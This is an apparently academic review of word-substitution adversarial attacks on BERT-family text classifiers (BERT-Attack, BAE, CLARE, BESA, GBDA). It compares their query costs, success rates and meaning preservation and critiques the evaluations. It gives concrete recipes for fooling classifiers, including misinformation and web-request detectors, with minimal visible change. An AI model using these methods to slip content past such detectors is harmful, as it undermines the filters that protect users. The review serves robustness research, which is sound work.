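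The similarity scores are harder to interpret. A BERT-Attack author told TextAttack's developers that the team discarded altered texts with low USE scores after the attacks finished, which lowers the success rate and raises the average similarity. The cut-off was between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and between 0 and 0.2 for those like MNLI. TextFooler applies its cut-off during the search, so it can try another candidate when one falls short. TextAttack's developers also pointed out that a real attacker couldn't use the training data to set a separate cut-off for each dataset, and they fixed theirs at 0.2.

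Part of the apparent advantage of BERT's predictions could also come from the two attacks' different filters and numbers of usable candidates. Zhan and colleagues criticise comparisons between attacks with different constraints for this reason.

BERT-Attack did less well on very short texts. Li and colleagues tested it on two natural language inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the latter with simpler sentences. Each example in these datasets is a pair of sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis, and they attacked the two separately.

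| Sentence under attack | Average words | Accuracy after BERT-Attack | Accuracy after TextFooler | Similarity, BERT-Attack | Similarity, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hypothesis | 8 | 7.4% | 4.0% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| SNLI premise | 18 | 16.1% | 20.8% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| MNLI hypothesis | 11 | 7.9% | 9.6% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| MNLI premise | 21 | 11.9% | 25.3% | 0.68 | 0.65 |

On SNLI hypotheses, TextFooler succeeded more often and kept the altered sentences closer to the originals. On MNLI hypotheses, BERT-Attack fooled the victim model more often but scored lower on similarity. BERT-Attack led on both measures for premises, which are about twice as long. The pattern was the same on a second MNLI test set, which contained kinds of writing absent from the training data. Li and colleagues attribute this pattern to the amount of context. An eight-word sentence gives BERT little context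 for choosing replacements, while a synonym list works as well for short sentences as for long ones. They suggest combining BERT's proposals with synonym lists for short texts.

### Where the queries go

BERT-Attack uses one query per word to rank the words. This takes about 215 of its 454 queries on an average IMDB review, but only about 43 of 213 on an AG News item. It uses the rest to try candidate replacements.

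Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, multiplied the share of words changed by the average length and estimated that BERT-Attack changes 9.5 words in an IMDB review and 6.6 in an AG News item. Dividing the remaining queries by these numbers gives about 25 and 26 queries per changed word. That is roughly half of the 48 candidates, which is plausible because the filters remove some and the attack stops at the first success. The same calculation gives 18 for Yelp but 69 for the news articles, which is more than the number of candidates for a word. The averages for those articles probably include many queries on words that the attack tried to replace and then left alone, or on texts where it failed.

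TextFooler uses as many queries as BERT-Attack to rank words, so its extra queries all come from trying candidate replacements. On IMDB it uses about 919 queries to try them, almost four times as many as BERT-Attack. BERT-Attack also saves time by not running USE during the search. It took 16 seconds on average to attack an IMDB review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for the genetic attack.

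An attacker can rank the words with fewer queries by giving up some accuracy. Ghosh and Rusert remove each half of the text in turn and keep the half whose removal lowers the victim's score more. They repeat this until one word is left, which takes about 2 log₂(n) queries for a text of n words. On IMDB, finding one important word took 17 queries on average and finding ten took 57, while testing every word took 231. But in 583 of 1,000 reviews, the ten words found by halving didn't include the word that the full ranking put first. In attacks on Yelp reviews, the method used 32% fewer queries and was 5 points less effective.

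*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* describes a compromise that finds the most important sentence first and then tests the words in it one by one. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this cut the average number of queries on IMDB from 425 to 362, while the success rate fell from 99% to 98%. Against Llama 3, a much larger and newer model, the sentence-based versions needed between 436 and 459 queries, more than the 430 needed with the ordinary ranking. Both studies took their synonyms from WordNet, so the savings for BERT-Attack could be different. They would also matter less on short texts such as AG News, where the ranking uses a small share of the queries.

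An attacker with access to the model's weights can avoid most of these queries by ranking the words by gradient. *WADBERT* (2026), a study of a detector for malicious web requests, tested BERT-Attack alongside A2T-MLM, which also gets its replacements from a masked language model but ranks words by gradient. A2T-MLM averaged 7 queries on one dataset and 57 on another. The study warns against comparing these numbers directly with those of black-box attacks, because A2T-MLM also gets information from the gradient, which isn't counted as queries.

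### What the ranking and the number of candidates contribute

To see how much the ranking matters, Li and colleagues ran the attack on MNLI with the words in different orders. The victim's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 7.9% when the attack started with the most important word, to 20.2% in random order, and to 27.2% when it started with the least important word. The share of words changed was 8.8%, 12.2% and 15.0%, respectively. The ranking clearly helps, but the attack greatly reduces accuracy even in the worst order. These figures match those for the attack on hypotheses, which average 11 words, and in such short sentences the attack soon reaches the important words in any order. The ranking would probably matter more in a long review, where an attack in random order could make most of its changes to words that hardly affect the victim.

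Raising K gives the attack more words to try and makes it more successful. Li and colleagues found that USE similarity fell by less than 2% as K grew, and concluded that the additional candidates were all reasonable. The measurement doesn't support that conclusion, because replacing one word in a 215-word review hardly changes the sentence vector, whichever word is used. A stable USE score is therefore compatible with some poor substitutes. Li and colleagues themselves took another result as a sign that some candidates with low BERT scores weren't meaningful. When they dropped the low-scoring candidates, the attack needed 440 queries instead of 454 on IMDB, and after-attack accuracy rose only from 11.4% to 12.4%.

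When Zhan and colleagues raised K from 10 to 50 candidates on AG News, the number of queries rose by 121% and the success rate by 19%. The attack changed 15% fewer words because it more often found a damaging replacement early, while perplexity and USE similarity shifted by about 1%. They advise against raising K blindly, because each additional query achieves less than the one before.

These settings vary between versions of the attack. By default, OpenAttack uses 36 candidates and changes at most about 20% of the words, half the limit Li and colleagues set. Results reported for "BERT-Attack" in two papers may therefore come from noticeably different attacks.

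### Other victims, transfer and retraining

The attack also works on models other than BERT. On IMDB, it cut the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, from 89.8% to 10.2% while changing 2.7% of the words. The accuracy of the larger version of BERT fell from 98.2% to 12.4%. ESIM, an LSTM-based model for sentence pairs, was harder to fool. The attack cut its accuracy on MNLI from 76.2% to 9.6%, but had to change 21.7% of the words, compared with 7.4% for the larger BERT. Li and colleagues suspect that ESIM is more resistant because it encodes the two sentences separately.

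BERT-Attack also tests transfer attacks, in which texts altered to fool one model are given to a second model. On IMDB these had a limited effect, and the second model still classified 71% to 87% of the texts correctly. On MNLI it classified only 43% to 60% correctly. Transfer was strongest between the two sizes of BERT, where accuracy roughly halved.

Li and colleagues don't explain why the MNLI texts transfer so much better. The models may share weaknesses, or some of the word replacements may have changed the correct answer. In the second case, a model that gave the new correct answer for a changed sentence pair would be counted as fooled.

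The researchers also generated altered texts from the MNLI training data, trained the victim model further on them and attacked it again. Accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 23.1%, while accuracy on unaltered pairs fell only slightly, from 85.1% to 84.6%. The attack had to change 10.5% of the words, up from 8.8%. It still succeeded on about 73% of the pairs that the retrained model had classified correctly, compared with 91% before retraining.

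### Whether the altered sentences keep their meaning

Li and colleagues asked three people to judge 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets, IMDB and MNLI. The judges labeled each text by majority vote and scored its meaning and grammar on a scale up to 5.

| Texts | Correct labels | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 91% | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| IMDB, altered | 85% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
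| MNLI, original | 90% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| MNLI, altered | 70% | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The labels held up well on IMDB, where a gap of six could easily be chance with only 100 texts of each kind. The gap of twenty on MNLI is very unlikely to be chance, and it means that people no longer gave the original label to about one in five of the altered pairs they would otherwise have got right. Li and colleagues attribute this to the words that a premise and its hypothesis often share, since changing one of them makes the relation harder to judge. They may be right, but if people who read a pair can't recover the original answer, the pair isn't a clear case of a model making a mistake that a human wouldn't.

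The meaning scores are limited evidence that BERT-Attack preserves meaning. Unaltered texts scored 3.9 and 4.1, although a text compared with itself should score 5, so the judges were apparently rating how much sense each text made by itself rather than how faithful it was to the original. The test also included no texts from TextFooler, so it can't show whether BERT's candidates preserve meaning better than TextFooler's counter-fitted neighbours do.

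Li and colleagues print examples of mixed quality. In a scathing review of a television version of *Northanger Abbey*, the attack changed "story" to "plot" near the end, and the victim model's prediction changed from negative to positive. This is a good adversarial example because no reader would notice a difference. In another review, the attack turned the prediction negative by changing "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it". The correct label is still positive, since the reviewer had just called it a film to "watch over and over again", but "inordinately" means "excessively" and hardly anyone would write it there.

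The MNLI example is the most doubtful. The attack changed the premise "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The hypothesis was that all of the rooms have balconies, and the victim model's answer changed from contradiction to neutral. The pair is about how many rooms have balconies, and "some" and "many" are different amounts. In strict logic, neither premise contradicts the hypothesis, since all the rooms might have balconies in either case. The original label depends on reading "some" as "not all", so the model's new answer is at least defensible.

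Li and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that BERT sometimes proposes antonyms or unrelated words. For sentiment tasks, they use a filter that reduces the number of antonyms. TextAttack's version of the attack has no such filter, and OpenAttack's version leaves it off by default, so researchers who use either library may get more reversals of meaning than Li and colleagues did. Independent studies, including *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), are much more critical of how well such attacks preserve meaning.

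## BAE and CLARE: masking, inserting and merging words

BERT-Attack leaves the word being replaced in the sentence and does little to check BERT's suggestions. Two other attacks from 2020 mask the word and check the suggestions more strictly, and they can also change the length of the text. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) can insert new words next to existing ones. A few months later, *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE, which can also merge two words into one.

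### How BAE changes a text

BAE ranks words as TextFooler does, by deleting each one in turn. Starting with the most important word, it puts a mask in the word's place, takes BERT's 50 most probable predictions and removes the following:

- stop words and, in sentiment tasks, antonyms, which it identifies with counter-fitted vectors;
- words that are a different part of speech from the original;
- words that bring the USE similarity between the altered and original texts below 0.8.

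BAE needs these filters because the masked word is hidden from BERT, which may predict its opposite. BAE picks among the remaining candidates by the same rule as TextFooler. BERT makes each prediction from the text as altered so far.

To insert a word, BAE puts the mask beside an important word instead of in its place. The part-of-speech filter doesn't apply here, since there is no original word to match. The attack has four modes:

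- BAE-R replaces the word.
- BAE-I inserts a new word to its left or right.
- BAE-R/I does one or the other at each position.
- BAE-R+I replaces the word and then inserts another beside the replacement.

One of the test sentences was "This film offers many delights and surprises". BAE-R changed it to "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", and BAE-R+I to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises". A BERT classifier rated both versions negative, although the second is, if anything, more favourable than the original. TextFooler's version, "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", also fooled the classifier, but it is ungrammatical and barely makes sense.

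### Replacement alone against a BERT classifier

Garg and Ramakrishnan tested the four modes and TextFooler on seven datasets. These are the BERT classifier's accuracies on four of them. TREC is a collection of short questions sorted by type of answer.

| Attack | Yelp | IMDB | MR | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 85% | 85.3% | 97.6% |
| TextFooler | 27% | 32% | 30.7% | 42.8% |
| BAE-R | 31% | 46% | 44.1% | 37.2% |
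| BAE-I | 25% | 31% | 32.1% | 32.2% |
| BAE-R/I | 16% | 22% | 20.3% | 23.6% |
| BAE-R+I | 12% | 16% | 19.2% | 20.2% |

The IMDB set here contains sentences of about 18 words each, whereas BERT-Attack was tested on full reviews. It has only 100 test sentences, so each percentage point is one sentence. But the gap between BAE-R and TextFooler is about as large on MR, which has 1,067 test sentences. BAE-R was the weaker attack on six of the seven datasets.

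Garg and Ramakrishnan attribute this to shared pretraining. The BERT that proposes the words and the BERT classifier had the same weights until the classifier was trained further for its task. A word that the first model predicts as likely in a sentence may therefore barely change the second model's internal representation of that sentence.

Their results for two other classifiers seem to support this. Against an LSTM and a convolutional network, neither of which is built on BERT, BAE-R beat TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons. But both classifiers used counter-fitted word vectors, which are also TextFooler's source of synonyms. The classifiers therefore received similar vectors for TextFooler's replacements and the original words, which may have weakened TextFooler in much the same way.

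Better evidence comes from *BESA* (2021), in which Yang, Liu and colleagues ran both attacks against classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa. They used the TextAttack library, whose version of BAE only replaces words. On film review sentences, BAE succeeded on 83% of texts against BERT and 90% against RoBERTa, while TextFooler succeeded on 74% and 77%. On all four datasets where they tested both classifiers, BAE's success rate relative to TextFooler's was 4 to 8 points higher against RoBERTa than against BERT. This fits the shared-pretraining explanation, but the effect is modest. TextFooler did better in Garg and Ramakrishnan's study, where the accuracies for film review sentences convert to success rates of 64% for TextFooler and 48% for BAE-R. Differences in how the two studies set up the attacks must matter at least as much as pretraining.

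BAE's filters probably also lower its success rate. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that on three misinformation detection tasks with a BERT victim, BAE changed the victim's answer for 60%, 18% and 51% of texts, while BERT-Attack changed it for 96%, 70% and 77%. Both attacks get their words from BERT, so shared pretraining can't explain that gap.

Insertion made up for much of the weakness. On film review sentences, 24% of the test set resisted BAE-R but not BAE-R/I, while only 13% resisted BAE-I but not BAE-R/I. Insertion also passes a USE similarity threshold more easily than replacement because it keeps all the original words in order. Against BERT on the IMDB sentences, the average similarity was 0.93 for BAE-I and 0.84 for BAE-R.

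It's unclear how BAE applied the threshold. On one set of product reviews, BAE-R's texts had an average similarity of 0.77 to the originals, which would be impossible if the attack had rejected every text below 0.8. It may have checked each change separately but not the finished text.

### How people rated BAE's sentences

For three of the datasets, Garg and Ramakrishnan mixed 100 original sentences with altered versions that had fooled the BERT classifier. Three people labelled the sentiment of each sentence. After reading 50 other originals to learn what the data looked like, they also rated each sentence's naturalness from 1 (certainly altered) to 5 (certainly original).

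People identified the correct sentiment in 90% to 96% of the original sentences, 84% to 85% of BAE-R's, 79% to 84% of BAE-R+I's and 79% to 83% of TextFooler's. On two of the datasets, the average naturalness ratings were about 4.3 for the originals, 3.9 for BAE-R, 3.7 to 3.8 for BAE-R+I and 3.2 to 3.4 for TextFooler.

BAE-R's sentences were clearly more natural than TextFooler's, although its lead on sentiment accuracy was only about one point on one dataset. The comparison may slightly favour BAE-R, because it included only successful attacks and BAE-R succeeded on fewer sentences, which may have been the ones that needed the least change. BAE-R also lowered people's accuracy by 6 to 11 points, so some of its apparent successes changed the sentiment or made it hard to tell.

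BAE-R+I had higher average USE similarity than BAE-R, but people preferred BAE-R for both sentiment and naturalness. Garg and Ramakrishnan took this as evidence against relying on USE to judge whether an attack preserves meaning.

### CLARE's three actions

CLARE also masks words before predicting them, but uses a small version of RoBERTa instead of BERT. At each position in the text, it can take one of three actions:

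- Replace puts a mask in place of one word and fills it.
- Insert adds a mask after the word and fills it, which makes the text one word longer.
- Merge puts a single mask in place of two neighbouring words and fills it, which makes the text one word shorter. The new word may be one of the original two, in which case the action amounts to a deletion.

Li, Zhang and colleagues limited merging to noun phrases, which produced more grammatical text. For each action, the candidate set contains the words that pass two thresholds:

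Z = {z : p(z | masked text) > k and Sim(x, x_z) > ℓ}

Here p is the probability RoBERTa gives to word z in the gap, x is the original text and x_z is the text with z filled in. The threshold k is meant to keep the text fluent, and ℓ is meant to keep it similar to the original. Sim is a USE score for only the words around the change. CLARE chooses the word from this set that gives the lowest victim model score for the correct class.

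TextAttack's version of CLARE sets ℓ at 0.7 and compares windows of 15 words. It requires a minimum RoBERTa probability of 0.0005 for replacements and 0.005 for merges, but sets no minimum for insertions. These limits are very loose, so a word can pass even if RoBERTa gives it a low probability.

CLARE also orders its changes differently from BERT-Attack and BAE, which rank words by masking or deleting them before looking for replacements. An important word may turn out to have no damaging substitute. CLARE first finds the best word for every action at every position in the original text. It keeps the most damaging action at each position, then applies these actions from most to least damaging until the prediction changes or it reaches a limit. Allowing only one action per position prevents it from, for example, merging "New York" into "Seattle" and then replacing that with "Boston".

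A news item from AG News shows the three actions at work. It contains the words "Amit Yoran, the government's cybersecurity chief, abruptly resigned yesterday". At the position of "cybersecurity", Li, Zhang and colleagues list these among the top candidates:

| Action | Masked text | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | the government's ___ chief | security, surveillance, cryptography, intelligence |
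| Insert | the government's cybersecurity ___ chief | technology, defense, intelligence, program |
| Merge | the government's ___ | chief, consultant, administrator, scientist |

Suppose the victim correctly labels the item as science and technology, with a score of 0.90 (all scores here are invented). Replacing "cybersecurity" with "intelligence" lowers the score to 0.65, inserting "defense" lowers it to 0.75, and merging the two words into "chief" lowers it to 0.40. CLARE keeps only the merge. If no action elsewhere in the text lowers the score further, CLARE applies the merge first, giving "the government's chief, abruptly resigned yesterday". If the victim now labels the text as another topic, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, CLARE applies the action on its list with the next largest drop in score.

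TextFooler couldn't have changed "cybersecurity", because the word isn't in its vocabulary. But the merge removes a strong clue that the story is about technology, so a person might now reasonably label it as politics.

### CLARE against BERT-Attack and TextFooler

Li, Zhang and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers with 1,000 texts of at most 100 words from each dataset. They compared CLARE with BERT-Attack, TextFooler and a version of TextFooler that uses GPT-2 to keep only the 20% of candidates that best fit the context. They left out BAE because they considered its performance similar to BERT-Attack's, but the misinformation results contradict this.

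The grammar column gives the average number of errors that a grammar checker found in the altered text beyond those in the original.

| Texts (original perplexity) | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (51.5) | TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163.3 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| | TextFooler + GPT-2 | 34.0% | 17.4% | 90.0 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
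| | BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 90.8 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| | CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 83.5 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| AG News (62.8) | TextFooler | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331.3 | 1.43 | 0.69 |
| | TextFooler + GPT-2 | 23.1% | 21.9% | 144.6 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| | BERT-Attack | 63.4% | 7.9% | 90.6 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| | CLARE | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86.0 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

CLARE came first on every measure, and its lead in success rate was much larger on AG News than on Yelp. Both older attacks did worse on AG News than in their original tests, where their success rates were close to 90%. One likely reason is that Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the punctuation, because they had found that removing it makes the victim model easier to fool. They also gave every attack the same local similarity check, which BERT-Attack originally lacked.

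The GPT-2 filter brought TextFooler's perplexity close to BERT-Attack's on Yelp and on two sets of sentence pairs, but not on AG News. It cut TextFooler's success rate to about half or less, since a fixed list of synonyms often contains few words that suit the sentence. The lower perplexity is weaker evidence of fluency than it appears, because the researchers used GPT-2 both to filter the words and to measure perplexity. The separate grammar checker found almost as many added errors on Yelp with the filter as without it.

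To find the source of CLARE's advantage, Li, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of it and repeated the AG News test. With replacement alone, its success rate was 66.7%, about 3 points above BERT-Attack's. Insertion alone achieved 68.1% and merging alone 47.2%. Most of the lead over BERT-Attack therefore comes from combining the actions rather than from masking or the better ordering. Without the probability threshold, success rose to 95.7%, but perplexity nearly doubled to 162.8 and similarity fell to 0.61.

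Li, Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with BERT supplying the candidates in place of RoBERTa. The success rate hardly changed, at 78.4%, but the attack had to change 8.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. They suggest that a model is harder to attack with its own information, which is close to Garg and Ramakrishnan's explanation for BAE. The difference may also arise because RoBERTa proposes better words.

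Human judges compared CLARE with TextFooler on 300 AG News items that both had attacked successfully, with five judgements on each pair. On closeness in meaning, 56% of the judgements favoured CLARE, 16% favoured TextFooler and 28% were neutral. On fluency and grammar, 42% favoured CLARE, 9% favoured TextFooler and 49% were neutral. Some of CLARE's large lead must come from changing about a quarter as many words as TextFooler.

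Under the instructions, judges were also supposed to ignore changes to names and numbers when comparing meaning. In one of CLARE's examples, a sports report from Los Angeles became one from "Milwaukee NEXT", and the judges would have had to overlook the change of city. Nouns made up 64% of the words CLARE replaced, so this rule may have hidden quite a few changes of meaning.

Judges who sorted the altered items by topic agreed with the original label 68% of the time for CLARE and 70% for TextFooler, a difference within the margin of error. They agreed only 71% of the time for the unaltered items, partly because topics such as business and technology overlap. Since the judges often disagreed with the labels even when nothing had been altered, their agreement is weak evidence of whether an attack preserves the labels.

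Insertion can change the correct answer even when the sentence stays fluent. In the first sentence of one pair, a woman snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". In the second, she "became frustrated when the spell didn't work". CLARE inserted "unexpected" after "nothing", and the victim model's answer changed from neutral to contradiction. The new answer is defensible, because if nothing unexpected happened, the spell may well have worked.

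### Why CLARE needs so many queries

An attack that first ranks the words tries candidates only at the positions it changes. For a text of n words, with c candidates per word and m changed words, it needs about n + cm queries. CLARE tries candidates for all three actions at every position, which takes up to 3cn queries. For a 100-word text with 50 candidates per word and five changes, the ranking attack needs about 350 queries and CLARE needs up to 15,000. CLARE's thresholds remove some candidates before querying the victim model, but the number of queries still grows with the length of the text and not just with the number of changes.

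*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* reports how many queries CLARE and PWWS, an older attack that uses WordNet synonyms, made in successful attacks on DistilBERT. The queries per word in the table are CLARE's average measured query count divided by the average length of the texts.

| Texts | Average words | CLARE queries | CLARE queries per word | PWWS queries |
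|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 215 | 29,460 | 137 | 1,498 |
| Yelp | 157 | 20,194 | 129 | 934 |
| AG News | 43 | 8,113 | 189 | 338 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20 | 1,605 | 80 | 139 |

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler needs roughly two to eight queries per word. CLARE's extra queries brought better results on AG News, where it succeeded on 97% of texts and changed 8% of the words, while PWWS succeeded on 62% and changed 20%. But against DeBERTa, another classifier, the researchers had to cap CLARE at 25,000 queries per IMDB review because of hardware limits, and it succeeded on only 51%.

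TextAttack's version of CLARE needs more queries than the original algorithm because it scores all the actions again after every change instead of only once. CLARE is probably impractical on long texts for an attacker who has to pay for each query or whose victim blocks unusually heavy use.

### Later changes to the recipe

BESA keeps BAE's masked predictions but changes the search. Yang and colleagues noticed that attacks that replace words in a fixed order often change more words than necessary. Replacing the three highest-ranked words may fail to fool a classifier even though replacing only the first and third would succeed, because the second replacement can reduce the effect of the others.

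BESA first chooses the most damaging replacement for each word, then uses simulated annealing to choose which replacements to combine. Simulated annealing is a search method that sometimes accepts a step in the wrong direction so that it doesn't get stuck. BESA tries to minimise

y = (victim's score for the correct class) + 0.01 × (number of changed words)

It picks a random word from near the top of the ranking, replaces it and recomputes y. If y falls, it keeps the change. If y rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that falls as the search goes on.

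With its published settings, BESA accepts nearly every change it tries. The temperature starts at 1,000 and the search ends once it drops below 50, so even a change that raised y by a full point would have at least a 98% chance of acceptance (e^(−1/50) ≈ 0.98). BESA's advantage may therefore come mostly from trying varied combinations of high-ranked words.

BESA outperformed BAE in Yang and colleagues' tests. Against BERT on full IMDB reviews, BESA succeeded on 99.8% of texts and changed 2.7% of the words, compared with 89.9% and 4.8% for BAE. On film review sentences, it succeeded on 97.9% and changed 11.0% of the words, compared with 83.2% and 14.4% for BAE. However, BESA's USE threshold was only 0.5, so a looser filter may account for part of the difference. BESA was also slower, taking 56,251 seconds on the IMDB reviews, more than seven times as long as BAE.

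*ValCAT* (2022) fills gaps of several consecutive words instead of one, using a model that can generate text of varying length. Chi (2022) did something similar with a version of GPT-2 trained to fill gaps, and reported higher success rates and greater similarity to the original text than CLARE.

*HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returns to synonym lists to attack models that match pictures with captions. It alters the picture and one word of the caption. For each word in the caption, the candidate replacements are all words whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.4 to that of the original. If a word has no counter-fitted vector, the attack uses BERT-Attack's method with 10 candidates instead. It then picks the altered caption that matches the picture least well according to a stand-in model.

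Liu and colleagues prefer the vectors because a masked language model relies on context alone and may fill the gap in "I ___ you" with either "love" or "hate". This objection applies fully to BAE and CLARE, but less to BERT-Attack, which leaves the original word visible. Synonym lists also suit captions, which are short and give BERT little context.

When Liu and colleagues left out the counter-fitted vectors, the attack succeeded less often. That result measures only how often the model fails to find the right match, so it doesn't show that the vectors preserve meaning better. The threshold of 0.4 is also much looser than TextFooler's 0.7, so the vectors may have raised the success rate simply by allowing more candidate words.

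## GBDA and TextGrad: gradient search with fluency built in

HotFlip estimates the effect of a whole word swap from the gradient at a single point, and its score doesn't measure fluency. Two later white-box attacks address both problems by taking small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one, and including fluency in the loss they minimize. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that takes its candidates from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack does, but searches them by gradient. Both papers compare their attack with BERT-Attack, though neither comparison is as straightforward as it looks.

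### How GBDA makes words adjustable

GBDA searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. It keeps a table of numbers, Θ, with one row for each token of the text and one column for each entry in the victim's vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities:

πᵢⱼ = exp(Θᵢⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(Θᵢᵥ)

Here πᵢⱼ is the probability that position i holds token j. Sampling one token from each row produces a text, and the attack adjusts Θ until the sampled texts tend to fool the victim model.

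At the start, every number in the table is zero except the one for the original token at each position, which is 12 or 15. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, that gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%.

A victim model normally looks up one embedding per token. GBDA instead gives it a mixed embedding, the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary weighted by their probabilities:

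e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ e(j)

A mixed embedding usually doesn't match any real word, but it changes smoothly as Θ changes, so the attacker can compute a gradient for every number in the table.

The attacker will eventually have to draw real words, and drawing is an abrupt choice with no useful derivative. GBDA gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which Jang and colleagues published in 2016. It starts from an exact way of drawing a token: add a random number gᵢⱼ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each Θᵢⱼ and take the token with the highest total. The relaxation keeps the random numbers but replaces "take the highest" with a softmax:

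π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

T is a temperature. When it is low, nearly all the weight goes to one token and the input resembles real text, while a higher T makes the input more of a blend of tokens.

### From a mixed embedding back to a word

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with the two-dimensional embeddings "charming" (2, 0), "quaint" (0, 2) and "dull" (−2, 0). The original word is "charming", and its row of Θ starts at (2, 0, 0), which gives probabilities of 79% for "charming" and just under 11% for each of the others.

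If the random numbers are −0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the totals are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.3. The temperature determines how far the words blend:

| Temperature | "charming" | "quaint" | "dull" | Mixed embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.15 | (0.68, 0.73) |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | (1.91, 0.09) |

Take the first row, and suppose that the gradient g of the loss at the mixed embedding ē is (1, −1). The attacker now wants the loss to fall, which here means moving left and up. At a temperature of 1, the derivative for each word's number in the table is

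∂L/∂Θⱼ = π̃ⱼ (eⱼ − ē) · g

This is HotFlip's score, except that the mixed embedding replaces the current word's embedding and the score is multiplied by each word's weight. It comes to 1.00 for "charming", −0.71 for "quaint" and −0.29 for "dull". A step of size 1 against the gradient changes the row from (2, 0, 0) to (1, 0.71, 0.29). The probability of "charming" falls to 45%, while "quaint" rises to 33% and "dull" to 22%.

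The attack repeats this with new random numbers and a new gradient each time. If the row ends at (−1, 3, 0), "quaint" has a probability of 94%. The attacker then draws a word using these probabilities.

The words drawn from a blend may not fool the victim model even if the blend does, because the model was trained only on real words. Guo and colleagues therefore draw up to 100 texts and submit them one at a time until the prediction changes.

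The search can also start slowly, because the derivatives for a whole row are close to zero when one token has nearly all the weight. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which uses the same relaxation without the random numbers, calls these derivatives vanishingly small. GBDA's random numbers should help, since some of them will shift weight to other tokens.

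### The three parts of the loss

GBDA minimises a sum of three terms, averaged over random draws:

loss = margin + λ_lm × (improbability of the text) + λ_sim × (1 − BERTScore)

The margin term makes the victim wrong. If φₖ is the victim's logit for class k and y is the correct class, the term is

max(φ_y − max_{k≠y} φₖ + κ, 0)

The margin loss falls to zero once a wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's by κ, which Guo and colleagues set to 3, 5 or 10. With a correct logit of 4, a best wrong logit of 1 and a κ of 5, the loss is 8. At zero it contributes no gradient, so the attack optimizes only the other two terms.

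The improbability term is the negative log-probability of the text under a language model that predicts each token from the ones before it. Perplexity is computed from the same quantity. The language model must use the same vocabulary as the victim because both take the same table of probabilities as input. No such model existed for BERT's vocabulary, so Guo and colleagues trained one.

BERTScore measures similarity to the original. A language model turns each token of both texts into a vector that depends on its context. For each token in the original, BERTScore finds the closest vector in the altered text, and it averages these best matches with more weight on rarer tokens:

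R = Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ (vᵢ · v′ⱼ)

The vectors v come from the original text and v′ from the altered one, and the weights w add up to 1. Because the vectors depend on context, the score can differ between uses of a word that a fixed list of synonyms treats alike.

TextFooler rejects any candidate that falls below its similarity threshold. GBDA instead adds weighted penalties for lost fluency and similarity to its loss, so a large enough gain on the margin can outweigh a loss of similarity. Guo and colleagues set λ_lm to 1 and chose λ_sim between 20 and 200 for each task. The only check they applied to the finished texts was whether the victim misclassified them.

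### Results when GBDA has the victim's weights

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per task, using 100 steps with 10 random draws per step. DBPedia is a collection of encyclopedia articles sorted by subject.

| Texts | GPT-2 accuracy | USE similarity | BERT accuracy | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 99.2% → 5.2% | 0.91 | 99.2% → 7.1% | 0.80 |
| AG News | 94.8% → 6.6% | 0.90 | 95.1% → 2.5% | 0.82 |
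| Yelp | 97.8% → 2.9% | 0.94 | 97.3% → 4.7% | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 93.8% → 7.6% | 0.98 | 93.0% → 3.0% | 0.92 |

The attack's success rate against BERT on AG News works out at 97%, compared with 89% in BERT-Attack's own paper, and its similarity score is also higher (0.82 versus 0.63).

The fluency term improves the text. One AG News item, headlined "Turkey a step closer to Brussels", reports that the European Commission will approve "accession talks with Turkey". Without the term, GBDA changed the headline to "Turkey a step closer to Uber" and produced fragments such as "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With the term, the altered item refers to "the eurozone Union" and accession talks with Barcelona. Both versions changed the victim model's classification from world news to business.

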